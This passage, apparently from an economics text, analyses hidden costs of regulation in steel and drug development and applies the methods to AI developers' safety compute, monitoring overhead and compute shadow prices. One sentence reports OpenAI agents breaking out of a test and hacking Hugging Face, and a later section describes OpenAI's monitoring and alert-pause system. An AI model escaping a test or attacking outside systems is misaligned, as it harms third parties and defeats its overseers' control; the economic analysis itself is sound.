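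They estimated how a mill's total production cost varied with its output, input prices, technical progress and the strictness of regulation, which they measured by reported environmental spending per ton. If reported spending had captured the full cost of regulation, an extra dollar of it would have been associated with an extra dollar of total cost. For a mill that made steel from ore at $360 a ton and reported $12 a ton of environmental spending, an extra dollar was associated with $9.23 of extra total cost. The other $8.23 was in the ordinary accounts: $3.33 under labour, $3.01 under materials, $0.95 under energy and $0.94 under capital. For a mini-mill, which melts scrap, the increase in total cost was $10.68.

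The mills had recorded all of this money, but not as environmental spending. An auditor would have found nothing wrong with the total, but a manager estimating the cost of a stricter rule could have got a figure nine or ten times too low. The gap is surprising because an industry that complained loudly about regulation had good reason to report a high figure. Joshi and Krishnan suggest that managers may not have known how large the hidden costs were, or may have thought that identifying them would cost more than it was worth.

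The $9.23 applies to one more dollar of reported spending. Multiplying it by all $12 would put the cost of regulation at $111 a ton, almost a third of the mill's total, but that assumes every earlier dollar had the same effect as the last one.

Morgenstern and colleagues used Census data too, but studied eleven industries and reached a very different answer. Their model, in simplified form, was:

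**ordinary production cost = cost predicted from output and input prices + α × reported environmental spending**

If α is zero, each dollar a plant reports spending to comply with the regulation costs it one dollar in total. If α is 1, it costs two dollars, because the plant's ordinary costs also rise by a dollar. If α is −1, it costs nothing, because savings elsewhere offset the spending.

They estimated α in two ways. The pooled method compares plants with one another as well as over time. The fixed-effects method, which they preferred, allows each plant its own cost level, so it relies on changes within each plant from year to year. The table uses their estimates to show the total cost of one more reported dollar in the four industries with the largest pollution spending. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

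| Industry | Records | Fixed effects | Range | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulp and paper | 615 | $0.38 | −$0.15 to $0.91 | $0.92 |
| Plastics | 404 | $1.38 | $0.01 to $2.75 | $0.87 |
| Petroleum refining | 717 | $1.59 | $0.43 to $2.75 | $2.56 |
| Steel | 536 | $0.93 | $0.01 to $1.85 | $2.98 |

Under the preferred method, only the estimate for pulp and paper differs significantly from one dollar, and reported spending in that industry overstates the cost. In the journal version, Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2001) again reported overstatement in one industry and no significant deviation in three.

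Their average for the four industries in 1999 was 73 cents, with more weight given to the more precise estimates. If the same four estimates are instead weighted by each industry's spending, to get the cost of all the spending together, the average is about $1.24, because petroleum refining spent by far the most and had the highest estimate. Another version of *The Cost of Environmental Protection* weighted by spending and arrived at 82 cents, with a standard error of 42 cents. These estimates therefore don't establish whether reported spending overstated or understated the true cost on average, but they are evidence against the claims that regulation was free and that hidden costs in these four industries were generally many times the visible ones.

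The seven industries that spent less on pollution control gave much more extreme results. In the fixed-effects estimates, an extra dollar of reported pollution control spending was associated with about $17 of total cost at semiconductor plants and about $21 at car plants. Morgenstern and colleagues suspected that their model failed to describe production in these industries. The car estimate, for instance, may have included the cost of making the cars themselves cleaner.

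### Why the steel estimates disagree

For steel alone, a reported dollar of pollution spending costs 93 cents in one study and $9 to $11 in the other. Much of the disagreement is about what to compare. Suppose a new mill reports $5 a ton of pollution spending and has total costs of $300 a ton, while an old mill reports $10 and has total costs of $350. The old mill reports $5 more and its total costs are $50 higher, which is $10 for each reported dollar. But worn-out furnaces or poor management may raise both the old mill's total costs and its need for pollution equipment. Now suppose the rules tighten, and each mill's reported spending and total costs both rise by $2 a ton. Comparing each mill with its own past gives $1 for each reported dollar.

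Morgenstern and colleagues raised this objection to a 1997 version of the steel study, which had put the cost of a reported dollar at $7 to $12. Their own steel estimate fell from $2.98 when they pooled the plants to $0.93 when they allowed for differences between them. That choice can't explain the whole gap between the two studies, though, since even $2.98 is less than a third of $9.23.

The form of the equation may explain another part of the gap. The steel study measured the percentage by which total cost rises when reported spending rises by 1 percent. For the mill that reported $12 a ton, 1 percent is 12 cents. At $9.23 for each dollar, those 12 cents raise total cost by about $1.11, or 0.31 percent. If the same percentage held for a mill with the same total cost that reported only $3 a ton, 3 cents of spending would also add $1.11, or $37 for each dollar. The least regulated mills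 would then have the largest hidden costs per reported dollar. Morgenstern and colleagues found this implausible and estimated the effect directly in dollars.

The fixed-effects method also has a weakness. Costs and spending vary up to twenty times as much between plants as within one plant over time, so the method discards most of the variation. If much of what remains is reporting error, it will push the estimate of α towards zero. Morgenstern and colleagues replied that they had found negative values, which such errors would have moved closer to zero. That is a good answer for pulp and paper, but it is less reassuring for steel, where the estimate was almost exactly zero.

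Fixed-effects estimates are still the better guide to what a change in regulation costs a given plant. The pellets and fuel changes show that hidden costs exist, but a ratio of nine or ten to one probably also reflects a good deal of old equipment and bad management. Both studies estimate the cost of producing a given output, so they leave out one part of the opportunity cost, the profit on steel or paper that a plant didn't sell because of the rules.

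### The cost of capital in drug development

A drug company may spend money on a compound ten years before it can sell the resulting drug. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, estimated what that wait adds to the cost of a new drug. Ten multinational companies gave them confidential data on 106 drugs first tested in people between 1995 and 2007.

They estimate that a company spends an average of $114.2 million on human trials for each drug that enters them, counting drugs dropped before the later, more expensive stages. Only 11.83 percent of these drugs win approval, so the trials cost $114.2 million ÷ 0.1183 = $965 million per approved drug, including the failures. Discovery and laboratory work before human trials add $430 million. The total is $1,395 million in 2013 dollars, which the paper calls the out-of-pocket cost.

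The next step, capitalization, adds the cost of capital: the return that investors give up by leaving their money in a drug project instead of another investment of similar risk. Drug companies raise most of their money by selling shares, on which they owe no interest, so most of this cost never appears in their accounts as an expense. It is an opportunity cost all the same, because investors who expected to earn less than they could elsewhere would not buy the shares. The formula is:

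**capitalized cost = spending × (1 + annual rate of return)^(years until approval)**

DiMasi and colleagues used a rate of 10.5 percent a year above inflation. They had estimated the return investors required from listed drug companies at several dates between 1994 and 2010, found a range of 9.4 to 11.8 percent, and chose roughly the middle. The table applies this rate, and a lower one for comparison, to a hypothetical drug on which a company spends $100 million at each of three dates.

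| When the company spends $100 million | Cost at approval, at 10.5% | Cost at approval, at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years before approval | $271 million | $163 million |
| 5 years before | $165 million | $128 million |
| 1 year before | $111 million | $105 million |
| Total for $300 million spent | $547 million | $396 million |

The same arithmetic reproduces the largest adjustment in the study. Companies took an average of 31.2 months from making a compound to testing it in people, and another 96.8 months to win approval, so the middle of the laboratory period falls about 9.4 years before approval. Over that time, the $430 million spent on laboratory work grows at 10.5 percent a year to about $1,096 million, close to the published $1,098 million. Trial costs grow less, from $965 million to $1,460 million, because companies spend that money later. The two adjusted figures add up to DiMasi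 and colleagues' total of $2,558 million, of which 45 percent is the cost of time.

That total can help a company decide whether to begin a research programme. Once a drug is approved, the money is sunk, so neither $1.4 billion nor $2.6 billion should affect whether the company keeps selling it.

### Objections to the drug estimate

Critics have attacked the data, the treatment of subsidies and the rate of return. *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* notes, in a summary of the dispute, that the companies chose whether to take part and reported their own costs. James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit group, wanted to know how many patients the trials had enrolled. In *The 2016 Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs*, Love (2016) compared the average trial costs, which total $339.3 million over the three phases, with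 an industry-sponsored estimate of $36,500 per patient. Dividing the total by the cost per patient implies about 9,300 patients, whereas companies win approval for most cancer drugs with a few hundred or a few thousand. Love says that DiMasi and his co-authors refused to disclose the numbers that would answer the question.

DiMasi and colleagues say they can't share the data, which belong to the companies. They defend the sample by noting that the ten companies accounted for 35 percent of both sales and research spending among the 50 largest, that they chose the drugs at random, and that they checked the results against independent data. These checks make a very unrepresentative sample less likely, but outsiders still can't test the trial costs on which the rest of the estimate depends. The Tufts University centre that ran the study gets part of its funding from drug companies, although DiMasi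 and colleagues say they had no outside funding for this work.

Love also objects that the $430 million for laboratory work is an assumption, since the authors had no laboratory costs for individual drugs. He overstates the point when he says they had no data of their own. The companies had reported their total yearly spending before and during human trials, and the authors used these totals to calculate that 30.8 percent of research spending came before trials. They matched laboratory spending with trial spending five years later. A four-year gap would have raised the $430 million by 6.8 percent, and a six-year gap would have lowered it by 8.5 percent. The figure is therefore better founded than Love allows. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, a later study, doesn't independently confirm it, because it adopted the same ratio for lack of laboratory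 costs for each drug.

Other researchers estimated much lower costs. Light and Warburton concluded that the team's previous estimate, from 2003, was 18 times too high. Prasad and Mailankody studied cancer drugs from companies with no other drug on the market and put the cost at $757 million, including opportunity cost. DiMasi answered that those companies had been unusually successful. This seriously weakens the lower figure, because a sample of companies that succeeded with a drug leaves out many that spent money and failed.

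The advocacy group Public Citizen, in *Pharmaceutical Research Costs*, accepts only the $1.4 billion as an actual cost and describes the other $1.2 billion as forgone returns. Those returns still belong in an economic cost, though the group's complaint is fair against anyone who says that a company "spent" $2.6 billion. The rate used to calculate the returns is more open to criticism, since the hypothetical drug above costs $151 million less at 5 percent than at 10.5 percent. DiMasi and colleagues defend their rate as the one that private investors in drug companies require. They accept that a lower, social rate would suit drugs developed by governments and charities, and they tested a wide range of other rates.

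Love notes that the estimate ignores a US tax credit worth half the cost of qualifying trials of drugs for rare diseases. DiMasi and colleagues chose pre-tax costs because they wanted to value the resources that research uses up. Love is right if the question is what a measure costs the company itself, and an analyst should then subtract any subsidy the company receives because of the measure.

### Applying these methods to AI developers

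We can't apply any of the ratios from these industries to AI. Multiplying the middle estimate of Anthropic's safety spending in the first half of 2026, $516 million, by the two estimated ratios for steel would give a true cost of either $480 million or $4.8 billion. The drug estimate is even less suitable, because it covers the whole cost of developing a product, most of which a company would incur even if it cared nothing about safety.

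The list of effects that a full survey would cover is more useful. An AI developer that requires two people to approve each large experiment loses flexibility, as a steel mill does when it can't choose its fuel, and the delay appears in its accounts only as ordinary wages. A developer that stops a training run to install safeguards can repair other faults at the same time, which offsets some of the cost. The safety team's budget includes neither effect.

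The Census Bureau collected yearly reports of pollution control spending from factories, but no government collects such reports of safety spending from AI developers. Even if one started, there would be too few developers for the same statistical analysis. Five companies reporting for three years would provide 15 records, compared with 536 for steel alone. The reports would also be hard to compare unless every company used the same rule to divide the joint costs of training that serves both safety and other purposes.

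Morgenstern and colleagues wrote that they would ideally have imposed stricter rules on a random group of plants and compared them with the rest. An AI developer could run this kind of experiment. A company with 40 research teams could apply a new security rule to 20 of them, chosen at random, and compare how much work each group finished in three months. The comparison would be imperfect because teams share chips and depend on one another's work, and it couldn't measure the effect of company-wide measures, such as holding back a release. But choosing the teams at random would keep the company from blaming the rule for slow work caused by bad management.

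The cost of a safety measure should include failed attempts, just as the cost of a new drug includes the drugs that failed. If a developer tries five ways of detecting dangerous requests at $4 million each and only one works, the working method cost $20 million. Reporting $4 million would lead managers to set aside too little for the next method.

The cost of capital matters much less for AI than for drugs, because developers replace their models quickly. If a company spends $500 million on a model six months before release, a return of 10.5 percent a year adds only about $26 million to the cost. Even if investors demanded 30 percent, it would add about $70 million. Over the 9.4 years of the drug example, the same 10.5 percent more than doubles the cost.

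Losing selling time is expensive when a product has a short life. If a model would have led the market for six months, but its developer releases it two months late and a rival's better model still arrives on the original date, it loses a third of that period. The loss also depends on what rivals do during the delay, so it doesn't build up steadily as a return on capital does. A two-week delay may cost little if no rival is ready, but a great deal if a rival releases a better model in the second week and large customers sign year-long contracts with that rival.

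## OpenAI's safety compute and the value of diverted chips

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged part of its compute to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more capable than people. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives the terms as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, over four years.

Ten months later Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people, reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute secured as of July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and teams with new projects could request extra chips between budgets. According to Fortune's sources, senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati,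 took part in the decisions. Several safety researchers left OpenAI the month Fortune's report appeared. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*, one of them blamed constant disagreements with top management over priorities such as safety and monitoring.

The routine refusals are good evidence that OpenAI wasn't working towards 20 percent, though Fortune's sources were anonymous and, with more than three years of the pledge remaining, OpenAI could have given little compute at first and much more later. The refusals are also evidence of an opportunity cost. The chips cost OpenAI the same whichever team used them, so managers who refused a request presumably expected the chips to be worth more in another use.

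In September 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review that the company had shifted between 5 and 10 percent of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). OpenAI was then under pressure because its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a test and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face.

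### What each percentage is a share of

Chen's figure and the 2023 pledge are percentages of different totals, so Chen's lower percentage doesn't necessarily mean less compute. The pledge was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that total stayed fixed while the company kept buying chips.

Suppose a developer's chips supply 100 units of compute in the first year, and its capacity then doubles every year. Over four years it uses 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units. A fifth of that total would be 300 units. A fifth of the original chips, running for all four years, would supply 80 units, or 5.3 percent of the total. If "compute secured" meant only one year's supply, the pledge would come to 20 units spread over four years, or 1.3 percent. If it also covered chips ordered but not yet received, the pledge would be larger. Fortune's sources compared the team's share with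 the fixed 2023 quantity, so the team fell well short of a target that was shrinking as a share of OpenAI's total compute.

It is also unclear whether Chen's 5 to 10 percent refers to all of OpenAI's compute or only to training compute. "Computing resources" suggests the former, but Chen was describing a shift away from training and may have meant the latter. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), Chen said that long-term research took the majority of the company's compute and investment. If research of all kinds uses more than half of the compute, moving 5 percent of the total takes less than 10 percent of research compute, and moving 10 percent takes less than 20 percent.

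The figure also describes a change, so it doesn't show how much compute went to safety before or goes to it now. It includes monitoring, which may account for much of the change. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers.

Some proposals set safety's share as a fraction of spending. Gan cites a 2024 paper in which Bengio and colleagues call for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A developer could meet that target partly by hiring people, without moving a third of its research chips to safety work.

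The table applies these percentages to a hypothetical developer with 100 units of compute, of which 50 are used to train new models, 5 for safety research and 45 to serve customers. The developer's capacity has doubled in each of the past three years. For comparison, the last row treats the proposed third of research budgets as a third of research compute.

| Claim | Denominator | Compute for safety |
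|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 percent moved to safety | All compute, 100 units | 5 to 10 units more |
| 5 to 10 percent moved to safety | Training compute, 50 units | 2.5 to 5 units more |
| 20 percent for safety | All compute, 100 units | 20 units in total |
| 20 percent for safety | Compute it had three years ago, 12.5 units | 2.5 units in total |
| One third for safety | Training and safety research, 55 units | 18.3 units in total |

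A pledge of 20 percent can therefore provide fewer chips than a shift of 5 percent. A company that quotes a share should say what it is a share of, on what date, and whether it is a total or an increase.

### The cost of diverting 10 units or 40

Knowing how many chips a developer diverted to safety still doesn't tell us what diverting them cost. Suppose a developer has bought 100 units of compute at $1 each and can't get any more this year. Its managers rank the possible uses other than safety from most to least valuable, and unit number q would add 5 − 0.035q dollars to profit, before subtracting the $1 the developer owes for it either way. The first unit would add almost $5 and the hundredth $1.50.

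If the developer diverts 10 units to safety, it gives up the least valuable uses, units 91 to 100. If it diverts 40, it also gives up more valuable ones. There are at least four ways to price the uses it gives up.

| Method | 10 units diverted | 40 units diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price, $1 a unit | $10 | $40 |
| Value of the last unit, $1.50, times the number diverted | $15 | $60 |
| Area under the value curve | $16.75 | $88 |
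| Average value of all 100 units, $3.25, times the number diverted | $32.50 | $130 |

The area is the right answer because it counts each diverted unit at the value of the use that the developer actually gives up. For a straight line, the calculation takes the average of the values at the two ends and multiplies it by the number of units. With 10 units diverted, the value runs from $1.50 at the hundredth unit to $1.85 at the ninetieth, so the cost is 10 × $1.675 = $16.75. With 40 diverted, it runs from $1.50 to $2.90, so the cost is 40 × $2.20 = $88. (This treats compute as finely divisible. Adding up ten whole units separately gives $16.58.)

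The general formula for cost, profit without the measure minus profit with it, gives the same result. Without safety work, the 100 units are worth $325 and cost $100, leaving a profit of $225. With 10 units diverted, the other 90 are worth $308.25 and the bill is still $100, leaving $208.25, which is $16.75 less. Adding the $10 purchase price of the diverted units would be a mistake, because the developer pays it in both cases.

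For any number of diverted units d, the cost in dollars is:

**cost = 1.50 × d + 0.0175 × d²**

The first term is the estimate from the last unit. The second is the inframarginal part, the extra value of the better uses that the developer gives up as the diversion grows. This part makes up 10 percent of the cost when d is 10 and 32 percent when d is 40. Multiplying d by the average value gives the correct cost only when the developer diverts everything, since 100 × $3.25 is the whole $325.

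All this assumes that safety work can use any chip. If it needs the developer's newest chips, and those are doing the most valuable work, diverting 10 units costs 10 × $4.825 = $48.25, nearly three times as much. Monitoring a large training run could raise the cost in this way if the monitoring system has to share those chips.

### Buying replacement compute

In the example, diverted compute costs more than its purchase price because the developer can't replace it. Once the developer can rent another unit, it no longer has to give up a use worth $1.85 or $2.90, and the diversion costs at most the rent.

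The next table shows what happens when a supplier offers extra compute at different prices. At $1.70, the developer first gives up its own uses worth less than $1.70 and then rents the rest.

| Price of extra compute | Cost of diverting 10 units | Cost of diverting 40 units |
|---|---|---|
| None for sale | $16.75 | $88 |
| $1.70 | $16.43 | $67.43 |
| $1.40 | $14 | $56 |
| $1 | $10 | $40 |

At a price of $1 per unit, the opportunity cost equals the accounting cost. The developer would want about 114 units for its other work, because the value of another unit falls to $1 at that point. If it also wants 10 units for safety, it buys about 124, and the safety work adds $10 to its bill.

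The cost of a diversion therefore depends on how far ahead the developer plans it. A safety team that asks for chips this week takes them from someone else. If it asks before the developer signs its next large contract, the developer can order more, and the cost is close to the contract price. This follows Coase's point that costs depend on how much notice a firm has. A four-year pledge gives the developer time to buy the chips, so it should cost less per chip than an emergency shift of the same size.

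The opportunity cost can also fall below the purchase price. Suppose demand weakens and unit q is worth 3 − 0.035q dollars, while the developer still owes $1 for each of its 100 units. Units beyond about the 86th have no valuable use. Diverting 10 units then has no opportunity cost, and diverting 40 has an opportunity cost of about $11.60, although the accounts still record $10 and $40.

### Evidence on the shadow price

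In the example, one more unit of compute adds $1.50 of profit, which is its shadow price. No developer publishes its actual shadow price of compute, but executives' statements, internal decisions and spending on extra chips give some idea of it.

OpenAI's leaders say the company is short of compute. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that it wouldn't have enough even for its two main priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* quotes him as saying that the world won't have enough compute to meet all the demand. OpenAI has an obvious reason to say this, since it is raising huge sums for data centres, and a shortage alone doesn't show how much one more chip would earn.

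OpenAI's treatment of its own researchers is more convincing evidence, because the company had to give something up. The Irish Times, which spoke to ten current and former employees, reports that researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that researchers outside language models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas. Teams working on image and video models felt neglected, and some senior staff left over the change in priorities. Executives were evidently giving up projects they thought had some value. The rejected projects also suggest what safety work would displace. In September 2026, a freed chip might have gone to a small experiment on an unfashionable idea, which is worth much less than an hour of the company's main training run.

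Even when safety work takes chips from an important model, managers may be able to limit the loss by reassigning the chips to other models. In August 2026 OpenAI moved its new Astra models into more secure computing environments because of their hacking ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall.

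Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the chips in the comparison. Of every 100 chips, Astra lost about 15, other models gained about 13, and the total fell by about 2. The opportunity cost of reassigning the 13 chips was the difference between what they would have contributed to Astra and what they contributed elsewhere. Treating all 15 as idle would overstate the opportunity cost. But the figures cover only one week and measure the number of chips rather than their value, and the reassigned chips might have been of little use to the other models.

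The training chips are even harder to price. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to build an automated AI researcher. Much of a training chip's value therefore depends on products that don't exist yet, and two well-informed managers could reasonably give estimates of that value that differ several-fold.

Anthropic's prospectus is more informative. The company has more demand than it can serve and, according to Tom's Hardware, runs its chips as a single shared resource, so a chip taken from research could in principle have served a customer. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the chips.

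The $2.08 of revenue for each dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026 is an average, so it corresponds to the $3.25 in the example rather than the $1.50. It was $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute did not track demand within each period, and revenue per dollar rose as customers arrived. The fivefold rise in the average doesn't show that the last chip became five times as valuable.

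The change between quarters is a little closer to a marginal figure. Rijo gives revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter and $16.96 billion for the third, a rise of $5.4 billion. At $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute, second-quarter compute cost about $5.56 billion. Third-quarter compute cost about $9.86 billion, about $4.3 billion more. Each additional dollar of compute came with $1.25 of additional revenue, well below the average. Partners' fees and marketing took about 20 percent of revenue in the first half of the year. At the same rate, about $1 of the $1.25 would remain, roughly what the compute cost.

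This calculation is still only a rough guide, because much of the extra compute went to research that may earn money later, and some of the extra revenue came from customers who would have signed up anyway. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters. But the calculation is a good reason not to value diverted chips at $2.08 for each dollar spent.

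The best evidence is what Anthropic paid when it ran short of compute. In the third quarter it used $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half of its compute spending. It told investors that this compute costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. A company that knowingly pays a premium for extra chips must expect them to be worth at least that price. If it can rent as many as it likes at that price, it will keep renting until the next chip is worth no more than its rent, so the short-term price is also a fair estimate of the shadow price. If suppliers run out first, the shadow price is higher.

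Anthropic did not disclose the premium, but the replacement cost can be estimated with assumed values. If short-term compute costs 50 percent more than multi-year compute, a safety team's chips recorded at $100 million in the third-quarter accounts, based on the average price, would cost about $125 million to replace at the short-term price. If short-term compute costs twice as much as multi-year compute, replacing them would cost about $149 million. Both figures are above the accounting cost but far below the $208 million estimate based on average revenue.

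Managers can also misjudge what extra chips will earn. Nolan reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19 to 15 percent in the third quarter, largely because of the expensive compute. Anthropic says it will be able to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated infrastructure comes online. If that happens, the cost of using a chip for safety should fall towards the contract price, as it does in the example.

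### Taking compute from customers or from research

A developer can get more compute for safety by serving customers less or by doing less research on making its models more capable. Gan built a model to find out which is cheaper. In the scenario, a company starts with 50 percent of its compute going to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. After 18 months it has an AI that outperforms top human experts, and capability research ends.

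A regulator divides the compute to make a loss of human control over AI as unlikely as possible, within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and no advance in capability can come more than 12 months late.

The value of customers' services grows with the square root of the compute they receive, so each added unit is worth less than the one before. Suppose safety's share rises from 5 to 14.77 percent and customers' share falls from 45 to 35.23 percent. Customers lose 22 percent of their compute, but the value of their services falls by only 1 − √(35.23 ÷ 45) = 11.5 percent, which reaches the regulator's limit. Here too, the loss is the area under the marginal value curve. Valuing every lost unit at the value of the first one taken would give 10.9 percent, and using the average value across customers' original compute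 would give 22 percent.

Taking compute from research delays progress instead. The pace of research also varies with the square root of its compute, so halving research's share slows it to 71 percent. The company then finishes in 22.1 months, about four months late. The delay would be 7.5 months if compute weren't growing, but it is shorter because the company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

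Each percentage point of compute moved to safety does more good if it comes from research than if it comes from customers. Both add the same amount of safety research, but taking compute from research also slows progress, which gives researchers longer to learn before each advance. Slower progress keeps the company at each dangerous stage for longer, but in the main scenario the extra learning outweighs that risk. Starting from the new split, with safety at 14.77 percent, a point from research reduces total risk 25 percent more than a point from customers.

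Moving a percentage point of compute from research to safety delays the end of capability research, and the cost of that delay depends on how many research chips can serve customers afterward. If all of them can, customers' share jumps to 95 percent when research ends, so a delay costs much more than if none can and the share returns to 45 percent. The table shows the cost of one more percentage point for safety, as a share of customers' services over the original 18 months.

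| Source of the extra point | Services lost | Risk reduced for each unit of services lost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.26% | 0.084 |
| Research, if all its chips can later serve customers | 2.11% | 0.062 |
| Research, if none can | 1.18% | 0.111 |

Research is the cheaper way to reduce risk if customers would get less than 63.5 percent of its chips after it ends. If they would get more, taking compute from customers is cheaper. The threshold also depends on the size of the programme. If the regulator lets customers lose 34.5 percent of their services instead of 11.5 percent, the threshold rises above 100 percent, and research is cheaper whatever happens to its chips. This is because customers then have so little compute left that each further unit is very valuable to them.

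A different starting split can also change the answer. Gan finds that when a company starts with more than about 64 percent of its compute in research, research is the cheaper source, even if all its chips could later serve customers. The paper concludes that Anthropic is above that level because at least 73 percent of its compute spending in 2026 was for something other than paying customers. But the 73 percent includes free access to Claude, which took up to 7 percent of compute spending, and safety research. Leaving out both, and using Anthropic's figure of 6 percent of research compute for safety, puts the rest at about 62 percent, or about 69 percent if free access used no compute. Both figures still include internal use of Claude, so Anthropic could be on either side of the line.

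Gan also finds that developers should divert compute from customers to safety early, because knowledge gained early reduces risk for longer and each percentage point of compute serves customers more as the number of chips grows. In the main scenario, the ratio of safety compute to customers' compute should fall by at least 10 percent a month. Starting a four-year pledge slowly and planning to catch up later would do the opposite.

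These results are for a hypothetical company. The split of compute is an assumption, and the estimates of danger come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In that example, the probability of losing control at full speed is 75 percent. Gan also reports results for 25 percent.

The model also counts the services that customers lose, not the developer's lost profit, and it contains no prices. Suppose a customer would have paid $20 for a service worth $100 to them, and the developer would have spent $8 on the compute to provide it. The developer loses only $12 of contribution margin, much less than the $100 of value the customer loses. For research, the model may instead understate the developer's loss, because it represents rivals only through the 12-month limit on delays, while a real developer that falls two months behind might lose its largest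 customers. A developer could therefore lose less money by taking compute from customers in cases where Gan's measure favours taking it from research.

Chen said that OpenAI's chips came from training. If the company matched Gan's scenario, and the shift was 5 to 10 percentage points of all compute for the whole 18 months, it would finish 0.6 to 1.3 months late by the same formulas. Raising safety's share to a third of research compute, all at the expense of capability research, would delay the finish by 1.8 months. To turn a delay into a cost, an analyst needs to know the profit lost per month of delay. If that were $500 million, an arbitrary figure, OpenAI's shift would cost roughly $300 million to $640 million.

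## Monitoring and filtering as a running cost

Some of the compute that OpenAI moved to safety in 2026 went to monitoring, which uses chips for as long as the monitored model is running. Filters that check customers' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content also use chips for as long as the model is running. Developers usually report the extra compute for such safeguards as an overhead, which is a percentage of the compute the model itself uses.

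### What OpenAI's 20 percent refers to

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. The post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), estimates the overhead of the company's new monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference is the computation a model uses to produce output, whether it is answering a customer or attempting a practice task during training.

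The new monitoring covered both evaluations and reinforcement learning (RL) when they involved tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. RL trains a model by rewarding good results on tasks. After 7 August, OpenAI also required the monitoring for every other use of Astra with tools. Astra was still unreleased, so the 20 percent figure covered research and internal work, not customers' conversations with ChatGPT.

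Some press coverage misreported the figure as a share of everything OpenAI owns. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described it as a fifth of a computing cluster. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* says AI companies devote 20 percent of their resources to alignment, but the article correctly explains that the figure is not a share of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers.

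OpenAI didn't say how much of its compute the monitoring covered. Chen said in September that 5 to 10 percent of computing resources had moved to safety, which gives a rough upper limit. If all of that went to monitoring at a 20 percent overhead, the monitored inference would amount to 25 to 50 percent of OpenAI's compute. The real share was probably lower, because compute had also gone to alignment research, according to a remark by chief executive Sam Altman that thezvi quotes. The upper limit excludes any monitoring that OpenAI already ran before the shift.

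Before the August change, OpenAI was already monitoring its largest RL runs and its employees' use of its best models. On those workloads, the change added only the difference between the new overhead and the old one, which OpenAI hasn't published.

The 20 percent is also an average, and OpenAI warns that the overhead varies substantially between workloads. A later description of the system, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, reports that most activity first goes through a screening that uses little compute, but the largest RL runs and employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, go straight to a review that uses more. That difference is a likely reason for the variation, and those workloads probably have an above-average overhead. However, only part of an RL run is inference, since the developer also uses compute to update the model. If inference takes 70 percent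 of a run's compute, a 20 percent overhead on inference adds 14 percent to the run's total compute.

Besides compute, monitoring takes staff time and can interrupt work. The most serious alerts go to OpenAI's safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the flagged activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If false alarms stopped a training run for two hours a day, it would lose 8 percent of its time, about half the loss from a 20 percent compute overhead.

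### From overhead to lost output

An overhead of 20 percent doesn't reduce output by 20 percent. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute, K, for a workload and its monitoring. If U is the compute left for useful work and o is the overhead, monitoring takes o × U. The two together use all the capacity:

**U + o × U = K, so U = K ÷ (1 + o)**

Without monitoring, useful work would get the whole of K. The share of output lost is therefore:

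**lost output = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + o) = o ÷ (1 + o)**

If monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute needed for a task, a developer with a fixed number of chips loses 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or 16.7 percent, of its output, because 20 of every 120 chips are used for monitoring. This calculation assumes that output rises in proportion to compute, which is roughly true of answering customers' requests but less so of research.

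With an overhead of 20 percent, a training run of fixed size takes 20 percent longer on the same chips, for example twelve weeks instead of ten, and the work finished each week falls by 16.7 percent. The two percentages are almost equal for small overheads. An overhead of 1 percent reduces output by 0.99 percent, but one of 50 percent reduces it by a third.

The loss applies only to the monitored workloads. Suppose they have 30 of a developer's 100 units of compute. If their monitoring must fit within those 30 units, it takes 5 and leaves 25 for useful work. The developer could instead keep all 30 for useful work by taking 6 units for monitoring from other work. Either loss is far below the 20 units that would come from treating the overhead as a fifth of the cluster.

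### Pricing the lost output

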